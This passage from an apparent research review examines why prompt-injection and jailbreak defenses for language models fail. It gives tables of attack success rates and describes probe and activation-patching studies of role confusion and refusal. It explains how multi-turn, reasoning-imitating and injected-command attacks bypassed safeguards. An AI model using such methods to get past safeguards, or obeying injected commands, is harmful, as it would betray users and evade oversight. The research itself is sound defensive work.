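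| Circuit Breakers | Harmful answers have recognizable internal representations, which training can disrupt whatever the attack. | 3.8% on average | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on examples of injections teaches the model to ignore them. | — | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Same idea as StruQ. | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Injections resemble earlier ones, so a classifier trained on those can flag them. | 15% | 90% |
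| PromptGuard | Same idea as Protect AI. | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Same idea as Protect AI. | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | A proprietary filter with the same purpose. | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Injected text will stop a test model from repeating a secret key. | Almost no missed injections | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | If the model makes the same tool call without the user's request, injected text must have caused it. | 23% | 95% |

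Some of the low earlier rates were due more to the model than to the defense. Spotlighting's 1% came from a model already trained to resist injections, and only 5% of the fixed attacks got past that model with no other defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same attacks succeeded 30% of the time without a defense and 28% of the time with Spotlighting. Comparing results with and without the defense on an ordinary model therefore gave little reason to believe that the markers worked as their designers supposed, even against fixed attacks.

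OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted attacks better. None of the fixed attacks worked on it, with or without a defense, so they couldn't show whether any defense helped. Adaptive attacks succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 81% with the Protect AI filter. Spotlighting may therefore help on this model, but the automated search's results vary a lot from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect a larger search budget to raise all these rates.

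People did better than the automated search. Both attempted 29 combinations of model, defense and task. At least one person succeeded in each combination, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

### Where the explanations went wrong

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request, which is supposed to work because injections succeed when the model loses track of that request. But in a common kind of successful injection, the model still kept track of the request and treated the attacker's task as part of the same job. Repeating the request could not help against these attacks because they did not compete with it. The explanation may still be right about other injections.

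Nasr and colleagues also found no measurable difference between the kinds of attacks that succeeded with and without the prompting defenses. If repeating the request had blocked one kind of attack, the successful attacks should have shifted toward other kinds.

The filters' developers wanted to detect text that would make a model act against its user, but they trained classifiers to detect text that resembles known injections. Many of the successful injections read like routine office instructions. Whether such an instruction is malicious depends on who wrote it and whether that person had the right to give it, which the wording alone often doesn't show. A stricter filter would catch more of these injections but would also block more ordinary mail. The filters already interfered with legitimate work. With Protect AI, the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74%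 to 39%.

MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool call again. This works only if injected text has the same effect in both runs. Nothing ensures that it will, and an attacker who knows about the second run has a reason to make the effects differ. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so knowing about the defense accounted for only a small part of their success.

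### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers had the most ambitious explanation of the twelve, based on the model's internal computation. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued that training a model against particular attacks leaves it open to new ones. They proposed instead to disrupt the internal representation that produces a harmful answer. They considered this representation "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it", so the defense should also work against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

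Let R be the original model's activations while it processes an answer, and R′ the activations of the retrained model on the same text. On a set of harmful answers, training minimizes

max(0, cos(R, R′)),

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. On a set of harmless conversations, it minimizes the distance between R and R′. The retrained model should then compute much the same thing as before on harmless material and something unrelated on harmful material, where it often produces gibberish. The explanation has three steps:

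1. A harmful answer has much the same internal representation whatever prompt led to it.
2. Training moves that representation somewhere else.
3. Once it has moved, the model can't complete the answer.

Zou and colleagues had direct evidence for the second step. They made the retrained model begin a harmful answer and compared its activations with the original model's. The activations diverged sharply from the tenth layer on, before the retrained model had written a word of its own. Their evidence for the third step was the gibberish and the low success rates. On Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, the average success rate over nine kinds of attack and plain requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8%.

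The first step had only indirect support, namely that the training had not included those attacks. Another of their experiments gave evidence against it. When they trained on one category of harm and tested on the others, protection depended largely on how closely the test category resembled the training material. A more general reason for doubt is that activations carry information from earlier words, so the representation of an answer can always change with the prompt. It might still keep some harmful feature in every context, but someone would have had to check that.

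Two months later, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had experienced red-teamers attack the model for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. The red-teamers had up to half an hour per attempt and could hold a conversation instead of sending one message. They succeeded on 51.7% of 240 harmful requests, compared with 8.3% for six automated single-message attacks combined. Against Cygnet, a stronger model from the same developers that also uses circuit breakers, the red-teamers had a 70.4% success rate. The developers had reported 0% for comparable automated attacks.

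These results counted against the explanation, which gives no reason for the number of turns to matter. They did not contradict the measurements by Zou and colleagues, who had limited their claim to single-turn conversations.

Some of the red-teamers thought the model produced gibberish only in response to certain words, even in harmless conversations. If so, the training had partly taught the model to react to vocabulary, another surrogate for harm. This evidence is weak because it comes from a few people's impressions, and some of their comments may be about a different defense in the same study.

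Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the faulty step inside the model. They used an automated version of Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak, which succeeded in 64.2% of trials against the original model and 54.2% against the circuit-breaker model, only a modest reduction. Two of the ten harmful requests accounted for nearly two-thirds of that reduction.

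Bullwinkel and colleagues then took the final, harmful answers from five successful conversations and kept their wording fixed while varying what came before. To read the activations, they trained probes on the harmful and harmless examples that Zou and colleagues had used. The probes classified new single-turn examples with 99.9% accuracy. When an answer followed a direct request for it, the probes labeled many of its words harmful. That share tended to fall as more of the conversation was restored, usually dropping sharply with the first added turn. With the whole conversation restored, the probes labeled most of the words harmless.

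This goes against the first step. The representation of a harmful answer depends on how the attacker obtained it, and the circuit breakers had learned to react to the form it takes after a direct request. The content of the earlier text mattered, rather than its division into turns, since the probes gave nearly the same readings when the whole exchange up to the last answer appeared in a single user message.

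The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may respond to some other difference between long conversations and the short training examples, rather than to harmfulness. They studied only one kind of jailbreak, in five conversations that they chose because the attack had worked. They did not use activation patching to test whether the shift in representation causes the failure or only accompanies it.

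Nasr and colleagues later reached a 100% attack success rate against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They attribute failures of this kind to training on a fixed set of attacks, which does not prepare a model for new ones. That explanation doesn't quite fit Circuit Breakers. Its developers trained on harmful answers, often with the request removed, to avoid depending on particular attacks, but the defense still depended on particular contexts.

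### An audit of stated assumptions

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested explanations more directly in *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), which covers six defenses that alter or inspect a model's input. For each defense, they wrote down the assumption it depends on, derived what the data should look like if the assumption were false, and fixed that prediction before looking at the results. They then ran 100 publicly available jailbreaks against six open models, along with a separate set of multi-turn attacks.

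Several of the defenses date from a time when the best-known automated attacks appended a string of odd characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM, for example, makes several copies of a prompt, changes a set number of characters in each, and goes by the majority of the model's answers. Its mathematical guarantee applies only if changing that many characters is enough to make the attack fail. Jailbreaks in ordinary prose usually keep their meaning despite a few typos, so Pratap and colleagues predicted that SmoothLLM would not reduce their success. The average success rate was 13.3% without the defense and 15.2% with it.

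Other predictions came true. Erase-and-Check deletes more and more of the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, assuming that the attack is at the end. The success rate was 13.2% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. A filter that flags improbable text flagged none of the jailbreaks in 3,000 checks. Its designers had said that it doesn't work on prompts written by people.

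The predictions were less accurate for a defense that hides some of the words in a prompt and has the model fill them in. Pratap and colleagues expected the model to reconstruct the attack, leaving its success rate about the same. On IBM's Granite 4.1, the rate fell from 56% to 28%, the largest change for any single-turn defense. They suggest that hiding words sometimes removes enough of the jailbreak's story to help a weak model refuse, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

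Pratap and colleagues' most surprising finding is that defenses sometimes make attacks succeed more often. The attack success rate rose in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defense. With SmoothLLM, it rose from 24% to 38% on Microsoft's Phi-4. They suggest that the characters SmoothLLM alters disguise wording the model has learned to refuse, while leaving the meaning clear. Researchers could test this by altering more characters and checking whether the success rate rises further.

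The count of 11 overstates the danger. Four of the six models refused every attack without a defense, so their attack success rates could only stay the same or rise. The other two models' rates could also fall, and they rose in four combinations and fell in six. One of the increases, from 0% to 5%, occurred with the filter for improbable text, which can only block prompts and so can't have caused it. Some of the other increases may also be due to chance. The increase for Phi-4 has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because it is the largest increase among 30 comparisons. The possibility that a defense can backfire is worth taking seriously, but these results are not yet strong evidence that any of these defenses does.

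The audit used jailbreaks already in circulation, so its results show that these defenses can fail even when attackers don't adapt. One of the six defenses monitors whole conversations, and Pratap and colleagues had to supply their own rule for when it should raise an alarm. Their version missed 88% of successful jailbreaks, but this result may not apply to the original.

### How understanding exposed false successes

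Researchers have also discovered, by understanding how a defense works, that its good test results were an artifact. The best-known case is *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which concerns programs that classify images. An attacker can alter the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person sees no change, yet the program mistakes a cat for a truck. To find the alteration, the attacker usually computes a *gradient*, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel's value to increase the program's error.

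One defense, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defense's designers thought that networks are easy to fool because they respond almost linearly to small changes, and that the encoding would break this pattern. In tests, a network that used the encoding and had also trained on altered images classified 80% of attacked images correctly.

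Athalye and colleagues found a different reason for the score. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row of ones and zeros unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined and can't guide an attacker. The tests relied on that gradient, so they failed to show that the network was still easy to fool. An attack that did not need the exact gradient cut accuracy from 80% to 30%. A network trained on altered images without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network easier to fool.

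In the original results, attackers with full access to the defended network reduced its accuracy only to 80%, while images prepared on a different network reduced it to 67%. More access should never make an attacker weaker, so the full-access attack had to be flawed. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defenses they examined from one 2018 conference owed their results to broken gradients. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

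The two other defenses used *adversarial training*, which generates attacks during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly. This method requires no theory of why networks are easy to fool. Athalye and colleagues could not push either defense below the results its developers had claimed, though those results were modest and held only for certain kinds of alteration.

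The same reasoning later cast doubt on Circuit Breakers. One of the warning signs from 2018 is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the input. Zou and colleagues had reported that an attack that changes the numbers a model converts its input into succeeded only 9.6% and 15.7% of the time on two models. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found this suspicious, improved the attack in three simple ways, and reached 100% on both. The attack requires access to the model's internals, so it is unrealistic for a model that people can reach only through a company's website. But Zou and colleagues had presented Circuit Breakers as removing a model's ability to produce harmful output, and the result shows that the ability was still there.

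Athalye and colleagues had cautioned that their five warning signs of broken gradients might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports that researchers nevertheless began to treat defenses with none of the signs as sound, although gradients can be broken without them.

### Bad reasoning or untested reasoning?

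One conclusion is that mechanistic reasoning is a poor guide to AI defenses. Capable researchers produced a dozen plausible explanations. Anyone who used them to predict how the defenses would do against strong attackers would have been badly wrong nearly every time. Adaptive attacks exposed the failures, and the attackers often didn't need to know why a defense was weak.

But most of these defenses had also done well in tests, so their failures are evidence against relying on weak tests at least as much as against relying on weak explanations. The twelve defenses also aren't a fair sample of all reasoning about defenses, because Nasr and colleagues left out systems that lock in the model's plan before it reads any outside text. They did so because attacks on such systems are bound to fail in most of their scenarios.

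The other conclusion is that nobody had tested whether the defenses worked for the reasons given. This seems right for most of the twelve. The main evidence for their explanations was that known attacks rarely succeeded, which could just as easily be true of a defense whose explanation was wrong.

Circuit Breakers is a harder case because its developers looked inside the model and found the effect they intended. However, they checked only the step that their training controlled, not the one that was supposed to make the defense work against new attacks, much as the early trials of the heart drugs measured extra beats rather than deaths. Checking the doubtful step would not have taken much work. Bullwinkel and colleagues did it with small probes and five conversations, and the Crescendo attack was already public when Zou and colleagues released their paper.

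So the second conclusion is closer to the truth, but testing the mechanism might not have been enough. Even if the representation of harmful answers had stayed the same across those five conversations, it could have changed in a sixth. We can be more confident in an explanation that has passed such tests, but it still needs to be tested with adaptive attacks aimed at its weakest step.

In these cases, reasoning about mechanisms worked better for predicting that a defense would fail than for predicting that it would hold. Pratap and colleagues correctly predicted several failures by identifying assumptions that didn't hold, and Schwinn and Geisler picked out a score that was too good to be true. This is partly because predicting failure is easier. A defense works as its designers say only if every step of their explanation holds against every attack, so a critic needs to find only one step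 that doesn't. The critics also tested their suspicions by running attacks, and they put more effort into this than most of the designers had.

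## What has interpretability found out about why attacks succeed?

Most of the explanations in the last section came from people who were building defenses and had not looked inside a model to check them. Other researchers start with attacks that work and study what happens in the network during them.

Interpretability studies provide different kinds of evidence about why attacks succeed. If a probe's score is higher when attacks succeed, researchers have found a correlation inside the model. If they change the text or the activations and the model's behavior changes, they have found a causal effect. To explain the behavior, they also have to trace how the attacker's text leads to the model's action, with evidence for each step.

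### Who the model takes to be speaking

The most developed explanation of prompt injection is *role confusion*. Ye and colleagues argue that a model identifies who wrote a passage mostly by how it sounds, and much less by the tags that mark its source. On this view, a command hidden in a web page works because it sounds like something a user wrote, so the model gives it a user's authority even though it is tagged as tool output.

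To test this, Ye and colleagues used the role probes described in the first section, which they had trained on identical text under five different tags. For each token, a probe gives a probability for each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the model's own reasoning "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

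They then used the probes on ordinary conversations. In a chat about growing tomatoes, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness with the correct tags and 83% with all the tags removed. When they put the whole conversation inside user tags, the reasoning still averaged 85% CoTness and only 2% Userness.

In a larger test on four open models and 200 real conversations, the researchers put users' messages inside tool tags, as if the messages had come from a web page. Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, although it should have dropped to nearly zero if tags alone determined the score. The score for the tool role never reached 20%.

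The researchers changed the tags and kept the words, so this effect comes from intervening on the input. It shows that style pushes the activations in the same direction as tags do, and usually more strongly. Ye and colleagues' probes could still tell the tags apart on neutral text, so the activations do contain some information about tags, and a model might also store such information in a form that a linear probe misses. Their conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations, is therefore too strong.

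### From perceived role to successful attack

To show that the role a model assigns to a text affects what it does, Ye and colleagues began with an attack that imitates the model's own reasoning. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time on six models that complied with at most 4% of the same harmful requests without it. It worked almost as often with absurd arguments (60%) as with plausible ones (63%).

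They then had another language model rewrite each imitation in ordinary language while keeping its argument. The average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the CoTness of the attacker's text fell from 79% to 29%. The model's genuine reasoning averaged 68%, less than the original imitations. Across 626 original and rewritten texts, attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

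A second experiment used ordinary prompt injections. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarize a web page that contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. The researchers put the same command in 212 framings, some of which attributed it to the user and others to a tool. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose almost steadily with the command's Userness, from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest.

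A graded relation like this is harder to produce by accident than a simple difference between two groups. But some framings might raise Userness and also, separately, make the command more persuasive. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a model of the probability of success, p, that included both the Userness U of the command and the role that the framing claimed for it:

log[p / (1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01 × U + r,

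where r is 0.84 if the framing attributed the command to the user, −0.64 if it attributed it to a tool, and 0 if it attributed it to the assistant. Among framings that claimed the same role, ten more percentage points of Userness went with 1.8 times the odds of success (95% interval 1.4 to 2.4). The probe was therefore picking up something that mattered beyond the claimed role.

Role confusion does not easily explain the term r, though. At the same level of Userness, attributing the command to the user rather than the assistant still multiplied the odds by 2.3. The term r would be zero if the attribution worked only by making the model perceive the command as the user's and the probe measured that perception accurately. Either the probe measures perceived role imperfectly, or the attribution also works in some other way.

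To reuse the algebra from the heart drug trial, let a be the effect of rewriting a text on its perceived role, b the effect of perceived role on the attack's success, and c the effect of rewriting on success by every other route. The rewriting experiment shows that both a and the total effect on success, a × b + c, are large. It can't separate b from c, because the researchers changed the text and not the model's internal state. The correlation between role scores and success suggests that b is large but doesn't establish it, just as the correlation between extra heartbeats and death didn't establish that the heartbeats caused the deaths.

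### Recognizing an attack and following it

Gupta and Tembey (2026), researchers at the security company Operant AI, tried an adapted role probe on other models. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, they compared five ways of detecting injections from a model's internal state, using 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and 1,000 harmless texts in the same layout. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

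| Detector and model | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted role probe, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Adapted role probe, Gemma 4 26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Probe trained to recognize injections, Qwen3.6-35B | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Probe trained to recognize injections, Gemma 4 26B | 0.82 | 0.98 |

The role probe picked out successful attacks better than failed ones, as role confusion predicts, although the difference on Gemma was small. The adapted probe measured how much a text resembled the developer's system message rather than a user message, so this isn't a strict replication. The evidence is also only a correlation, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that successful and failed attacks may differ in wording, length and source.

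Gupta and Tembey trained a probe to recognize injections, and it scored failed attacks higher than successful ones. They suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognize and refuse, while a subtle one can steer the model without standing out. If so, a high score from such a probe may mean that the attack is about to fail.

Models don't always resist the attacks they recognize, either. Gupta and Tembey describe an experiment by Dong and colleagues on 634 cases in which the model Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and a probe had flagged it. In 47% of these cases, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk but took no defensive action. This suggests that perception isn't the only problem, although Ye and colleagues argue that prompt injection is a failure of perception and not of obedience. The experiment doesn't refute them, because a model can notice a risk and still misjudge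 who is speaking.

A probe may also respond to something other than what its designers intended. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined the usual test of injection probes on agents, which compares moments just after an agent has read an injection with other moments in the same attacked runs. A simple classifier scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on this test using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, with no information from inside the model. It scored only 0.65 to 0.75 when the comparison was with the same moment in the same conversation without the injection.

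Real probes had learned some of the same shortcuts. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the matching moments without an injection, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. When Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data, these rates fell to 17% and 11%. Their result supports Ye and colleagues' choice to train role probes on the same text under every tag. It is also a reason for caution about the graded relation between perceived role and attack success, because the framings in that comparison differed in many other ways.

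### What can be read and what can be changed

Someone using a probe as a filter may not care whether the model uses the information the probe detects. But an explanation of the model's behavior depends on whether the model uses that information, which activation patching can help test. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used both probes and activation patching in *Readable Before Actionable* to study whether a model treats a command as an instruction to carry out or as material to work on.

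They wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command followed a request to either execute or summarize it, with or without quotation marks. In the hardest test, they reversed the link between role and quotation marks, so a probe that relied on punctuation would have failed. The probe scored 0.924 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B, while a classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

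This need not contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that style outweighs the tags, because the two teams mean different things by "role". Ye and colleagues studied who the model takes to be speaking. Yu and colleagues put everything in the user's message and studied whether the model can tell if the user wants the command carried out. A model could easily be good at the second task, which depends on ordinary reading, and bad at the first.

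Yu and colleagues then tested whether changing this information changes what the model does. They computed the average activations for instructions and for data, and took the direction d from one average to the other, scaled to length one. For any two internal states h and h_D, the difference between them splits into a part along d and a remainder. With P = ddᵀ, which picks out the part along d, the two patched states are

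h_role = h + P(h_D − h),

h_rest = h + (I − P)(h_D − h).

The model had to name one of two tools, a calculator or a weather service. The state h came from an arithmetic request, and h_D came from a weather request. Over 100 pairs of requests, the researchers patched the state at the last token before the answer and counted how often the model switched to the weather tool. Qwen 2.5 7B has 28 layers.

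| Layer | Whole state replaced | Only the part along d | Only the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

A probe could read the role at earlier layers, but patching along d had almost no effect until layer 18. Yu and colleagues call this a gap between readability and "actionability".

The intervention has a large effect, but it isn't clear that the effect has to do with role. Both requests were genuine instructions from the user, so if d carried only information about role, the two states would have had nearly the same value along d, and swapping those values would have changed little. By layer 18, d must therefore also carry information about which tool the model is going to name. One possible reason is that d came from comparing commands the model was about to carry out with commands it was about to summarize,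 so it may partly encode the model's next action. Yu and colleagues caution that the pairs don't isolate role and that the result doesn't show how an unmodified model uses d.

Results on more realistic attacks give further reason for doubt. Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a test environment in which agents work with simulated office applications. Whenever a state went further along a chosen direction than the average for harmless prompts, they pushed it back. On simple artificial injections, doing this along the role direction lowered the attack success rate from 46% to 26%. On 240 attacks in a simulated version of Slack, it lowered the rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%, about as much as a random direction did.

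A different direction worked better in the late layers. It ran from the average state in runs where the agent resisted an attack to the average state in runs where the attack succeeded, and using it lowered the rate to 21.2%. So the late layers do affect whether an attack succeeds. But because this direction is defined by the outcome, we can learn little from its success about which property of the state matters.

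Such directions also did not carry over from one application to another. The table shows attack success rates from a version of the experiment in which Yu and colleagues estimated the directions slightly differently.

| Where the direction came from | Attacks in Slack | Attacks in an office workspace |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 34.6% | 31.2% |
| Slack | 21.8% | 30.5% |
| Office workspace | 32.2% | 20.2% |

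Each direction helped in the application it came from and did almost nothing in the other. The same was true of directions from simple tool outputs and from an agent's stored memory. Yet a probe identified the role across these channels with a score of 0.972, and still scored 0.958 after Yu and colleagues removed the information that identified the channel. The signal the probe detects seems to be fairly general, but the changes that stop attacks are specific to a setting. If role were the common cause of successful attacks in all these settings, we would expect one correction to help in most of them.

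### Where compliance can be reversed

In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) used patching to look for where in the network a model gives in. They made each model a customer service agent for a fictional company and sent it messages telling it to abandon that role. When the model complied, they reran it and replaced its state at the prompt's last token in one layer with the average from runs in which it had resisted.

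In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, this made little difference up to layer 18. At layer 24, it made the model resist in 92% of the cases where it had complied. Other models behaved similarly. Their peak effects were 77% or more and always occurred in roughly the last 40% of the network. The peak effect was much larger than that of random changes of the same size.

Messages that succeed may differ from messages that fail, so the team also looked at prompts that worked only some of the time. Inserting the average resistant state at layer 24 on these prompts raised the chance of resisting from 57% to 93%. Inserting the average compliant state had little effect, with the chance at 54%. This is good evidence that the state at that layer affects the outcome in this setting.

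Each layer adds the outputs of two parts, attention and the MLP, to the state it receives from the layer below. Patching the whole state at layer 24 reversed 90.5% of cases, but patching only one of these outputs there reversed about 21%. Most of what mattered had therefore arrived from earlier layers, so the result doesn't show that the model "decides" at layer 24. Wen and colleagues accept this and call layer 24 a "leverage point". Intervening there can work because the contributions of earlier layers have already been combined.

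They also found that a probe could detect attacks from the first layer, and they describe their models as knowing about the attack early and acting on it late. That description is generous, because the first-layer probe had apparently learned to spot certain words. When the researchers replaced letters in the attacks with similar-looking digits, it caught only 13% of them, while a probe at layer 24 caught them all. Detection was also perfect on ordinary examples before the model was trained to follow instructions, when it complied with 65% of the attacks. After the training it complied with 28%, so its added resistance did not come from attacks becoming easier to detect in its activations.

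The patching effect depended heavily on the setting. With more varied attacks from two public collections, patching at the same layer reversed only 12% of cases, compared with 1% for a random change. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, patching the best layer reversed 21%. In agents that took several steps, where prompt injection does most of its damage, patching a single token did no better than a random change at any layer, perhaps because the outcome depends on many generated tokens.

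### What jailbreaks do to refusal

Jailbreaks need a different explanation from injections, because the user is entitled to give instructions but the model is supposed to refuse some of them. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studied seven kinds of jailbreak on five older open models from the Llama and Vicuna families.

Researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless variants, such as a question about stealing personal information from one about protecting it. The probes were about 99% accurate on the middle and later layers of Llama 2 7B. Many jailbreaks caused the probes to classify harmful requests as harmless, and some did so all the way to the last layer.

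To find the components that promote refusal, they calculated how much each component's output raised the score of a refusal word such as "Sorry" relative to an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) contributed most to refusal, and another contributed most to agreement. The table shows each head's activity, scaled so that 1 is the agreement head's usual level on harmless requests and the refusal head's usual level on harmful ones. The last five rows are published jailbreak methods.

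| Prompt | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He et al. conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement, but their figures don't quite support this. DeepInception fits the description well, but GCG and PAIR left the refusal head as active as an ordinary harmful request did, and AutoDAN hardly affected the agreement head. The jailbreaks seem to have at least partly different effects inside the model, so a defense that restored the refusal head's activity might do nothing against GCG.

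Jailbreaks that moved the probe's reading of a request further toward harmless also tended to shift these components more. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the model, so one measure accounts for roughly 40% to 60% of the variation in the other. Some correlation is expected anyway, because a model's internal state is a running total of what its components add to it, and because the researchers used the probe's direction to choose the words they judged the components by.

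These findings are all correlational. He et al. measured what the components contribute, but did not switch them off or restore them during a jailbreak to see whether the model's answer changed. They propose such interventions as a defense, and trying them would also test the explanation.

### How far role confusion explains prompt injection

Role confusion is the best candidate explanation among these findings, because it connects the attacker's text to the model's action through a state that researchers can measure. Though not devised to do so, it also accounts for why a user's instructions often override the system message, where developers put their most important instructions. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b represents text as a system message mainly because it comes early. Untagged text at the very start scored close to 100% on the system role, while a correctly tagged system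 message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%. On 160 prompts with conflicting instructions, the balance of system and user scores predicted which instruction the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction based on length.

The evidence is strong that style affects perceived role, at least in the four models that Ye and colleagues examined. The evidence that perceived role makes a model obey is weaker. None of these studies changed only the perceived speaker of an injected command, and not its words, during an attack. A researcher could test this by patching the command's activations so that its Userness matched that of ordinary tool output, then checking whether the attack still worked. Changes of the same size in other directions would serve as a control. The failure of the role direction in simulated Slack is only weak evidence against perceived role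 as the explanation, because Yu and colleagues measured a different kind of role.

The explanation must also account for failed attacks. On gpt-oss-20b, users' messages inside tool tags had an average Userness of 88%, yet in a separate test ordinary injections succeeded only 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues think models resist many injections because they have memorized familiar attacks. This is plausible and fits the poor record of defenses against new attacks, but they inferred it from models' behavior rather than from memorized patterns found inside a model.

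All the internal measurements come from open models, most with 4 to 35 billion parameters and none with more than 120 billion. The attack that imitates reasoning also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but outsiders can't examine their activations, so it is an extrapolation to say that it works there for the same reason. Nearly all the probes are linear, so they can find information that lies along a direction in the activations but may miss information stored in a more complicated way.

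Attackers in these studies rarely adapted to what the researchers had found, and the defenses did poorly when they did. On Llama 3.1 8B, adaptive attacks succeeded essentially as often with Yu and colleagues' intervention (27.4%) as without it (26.3%). Wen and colleagues' detector at layer 24 caught every ordinary injection in one test, but only 48% of attacks that the researchers had optimized to lower its score.

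## Can interpretability tell us how a defense will fare against new attacks?

A test can include only attacks that somebody has already thought of, but a company that relies on a defense also needs to know how it will handle new ones. The strongest argument for mechanistic evidence is that predictions about new attacks are justified only if we know why the defense stopped the attacks in the test. Someone who knows the reason can ask whether it also applies to an attack that nobody has tried.

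### Extrapolation in medicine

Clinical trials leave a similar gap. They often exclude patients who are very old, very ill or pregnant, and doctors then want to know whether the drug will work for those patients too. Williamson describes this as *extrapolation* from a source population, in which researchers can run good studies, to a target population, in which they can't. The simplest version of the inference is:

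1. The treatment works in the source population.
2. The two populations are alike in every respect that affects whether it works.
3. Therefore the treatment works in the target population.

For a defense, the source is the attacks that red-teamers have tried, and the target is the attacks that people will try later.

The second premise is hard to establish. The philosopher Daniel Steel asks how anyone could know it "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target", and calls this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. If the only way to find out whether a new attack resembles the old ones in the relevant respects is to run it against the defense, then we learn whether the defense stops it without needing to extrapolate.

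Steel's solution is to compare only parts of the mechanism. Researchers first work out in detail how the cause produces its effect in the source population. They then check the target population at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. For example, if a chemical causes cancer in rats, they can check whether human enzymes turn it into the same products, even if they don't know whether it causes cancer in people.

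The International Agency for Research on Cancer has decided cases this way. It had no human studies that measured both exposure to benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical in smoke, and the relevant cancers. But it had excellent animal studies, a detailed account of how the chemical causes cancer in animals and strong evidence that it works similarly in people, so it considered the chemical an established cause of human cancer. The agency also had no human studies of d-limonene, a chemical in citrus peel. D-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but a protein that only male rats have causes their kidney damage, so the agency did not extend the conclusion to people.

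Both chemicals caused cancer in animals, but they received different verdicts because of what was known about their mechanisms. Interpretability would be just as useful if it could show which of two defenses with equally good test results will hold against new attacks.

Judgments about mechanisms can also change. In 2000 the agency lowered its rating of DEHP, another chemical that causes cancer in animals, because the mechanism in rats and mice seemed irrelevant to people. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways, some of them relevant to people, and the agency raised the rating.

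Howick and two colleagues object that knowledge of mechanisms is often too incomplete to support extrapolation. Williamson replies that researchers don't always need the details. They can also infer that two species are similar from how closely related the species are, or from an effect having appeared in every species tested so far. This reply is fair, but it weakens the claim that *only* knowing why a defense works can justify a prediction. If a defense has withstood ten new kinds of attack in a row, that is some reason to expect it to withstand the eleventh, even if nobody knows why it works.

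### What is different about attacks

In one respect, extrapolating from known attacks to a new one should be easier than extrapolating from rats to people. Rats and people have different enzymes, but a model processes every attack with the same weights. The extrapolation therefore depends only on whether the new attack works through the same parts of the model as the known ones.

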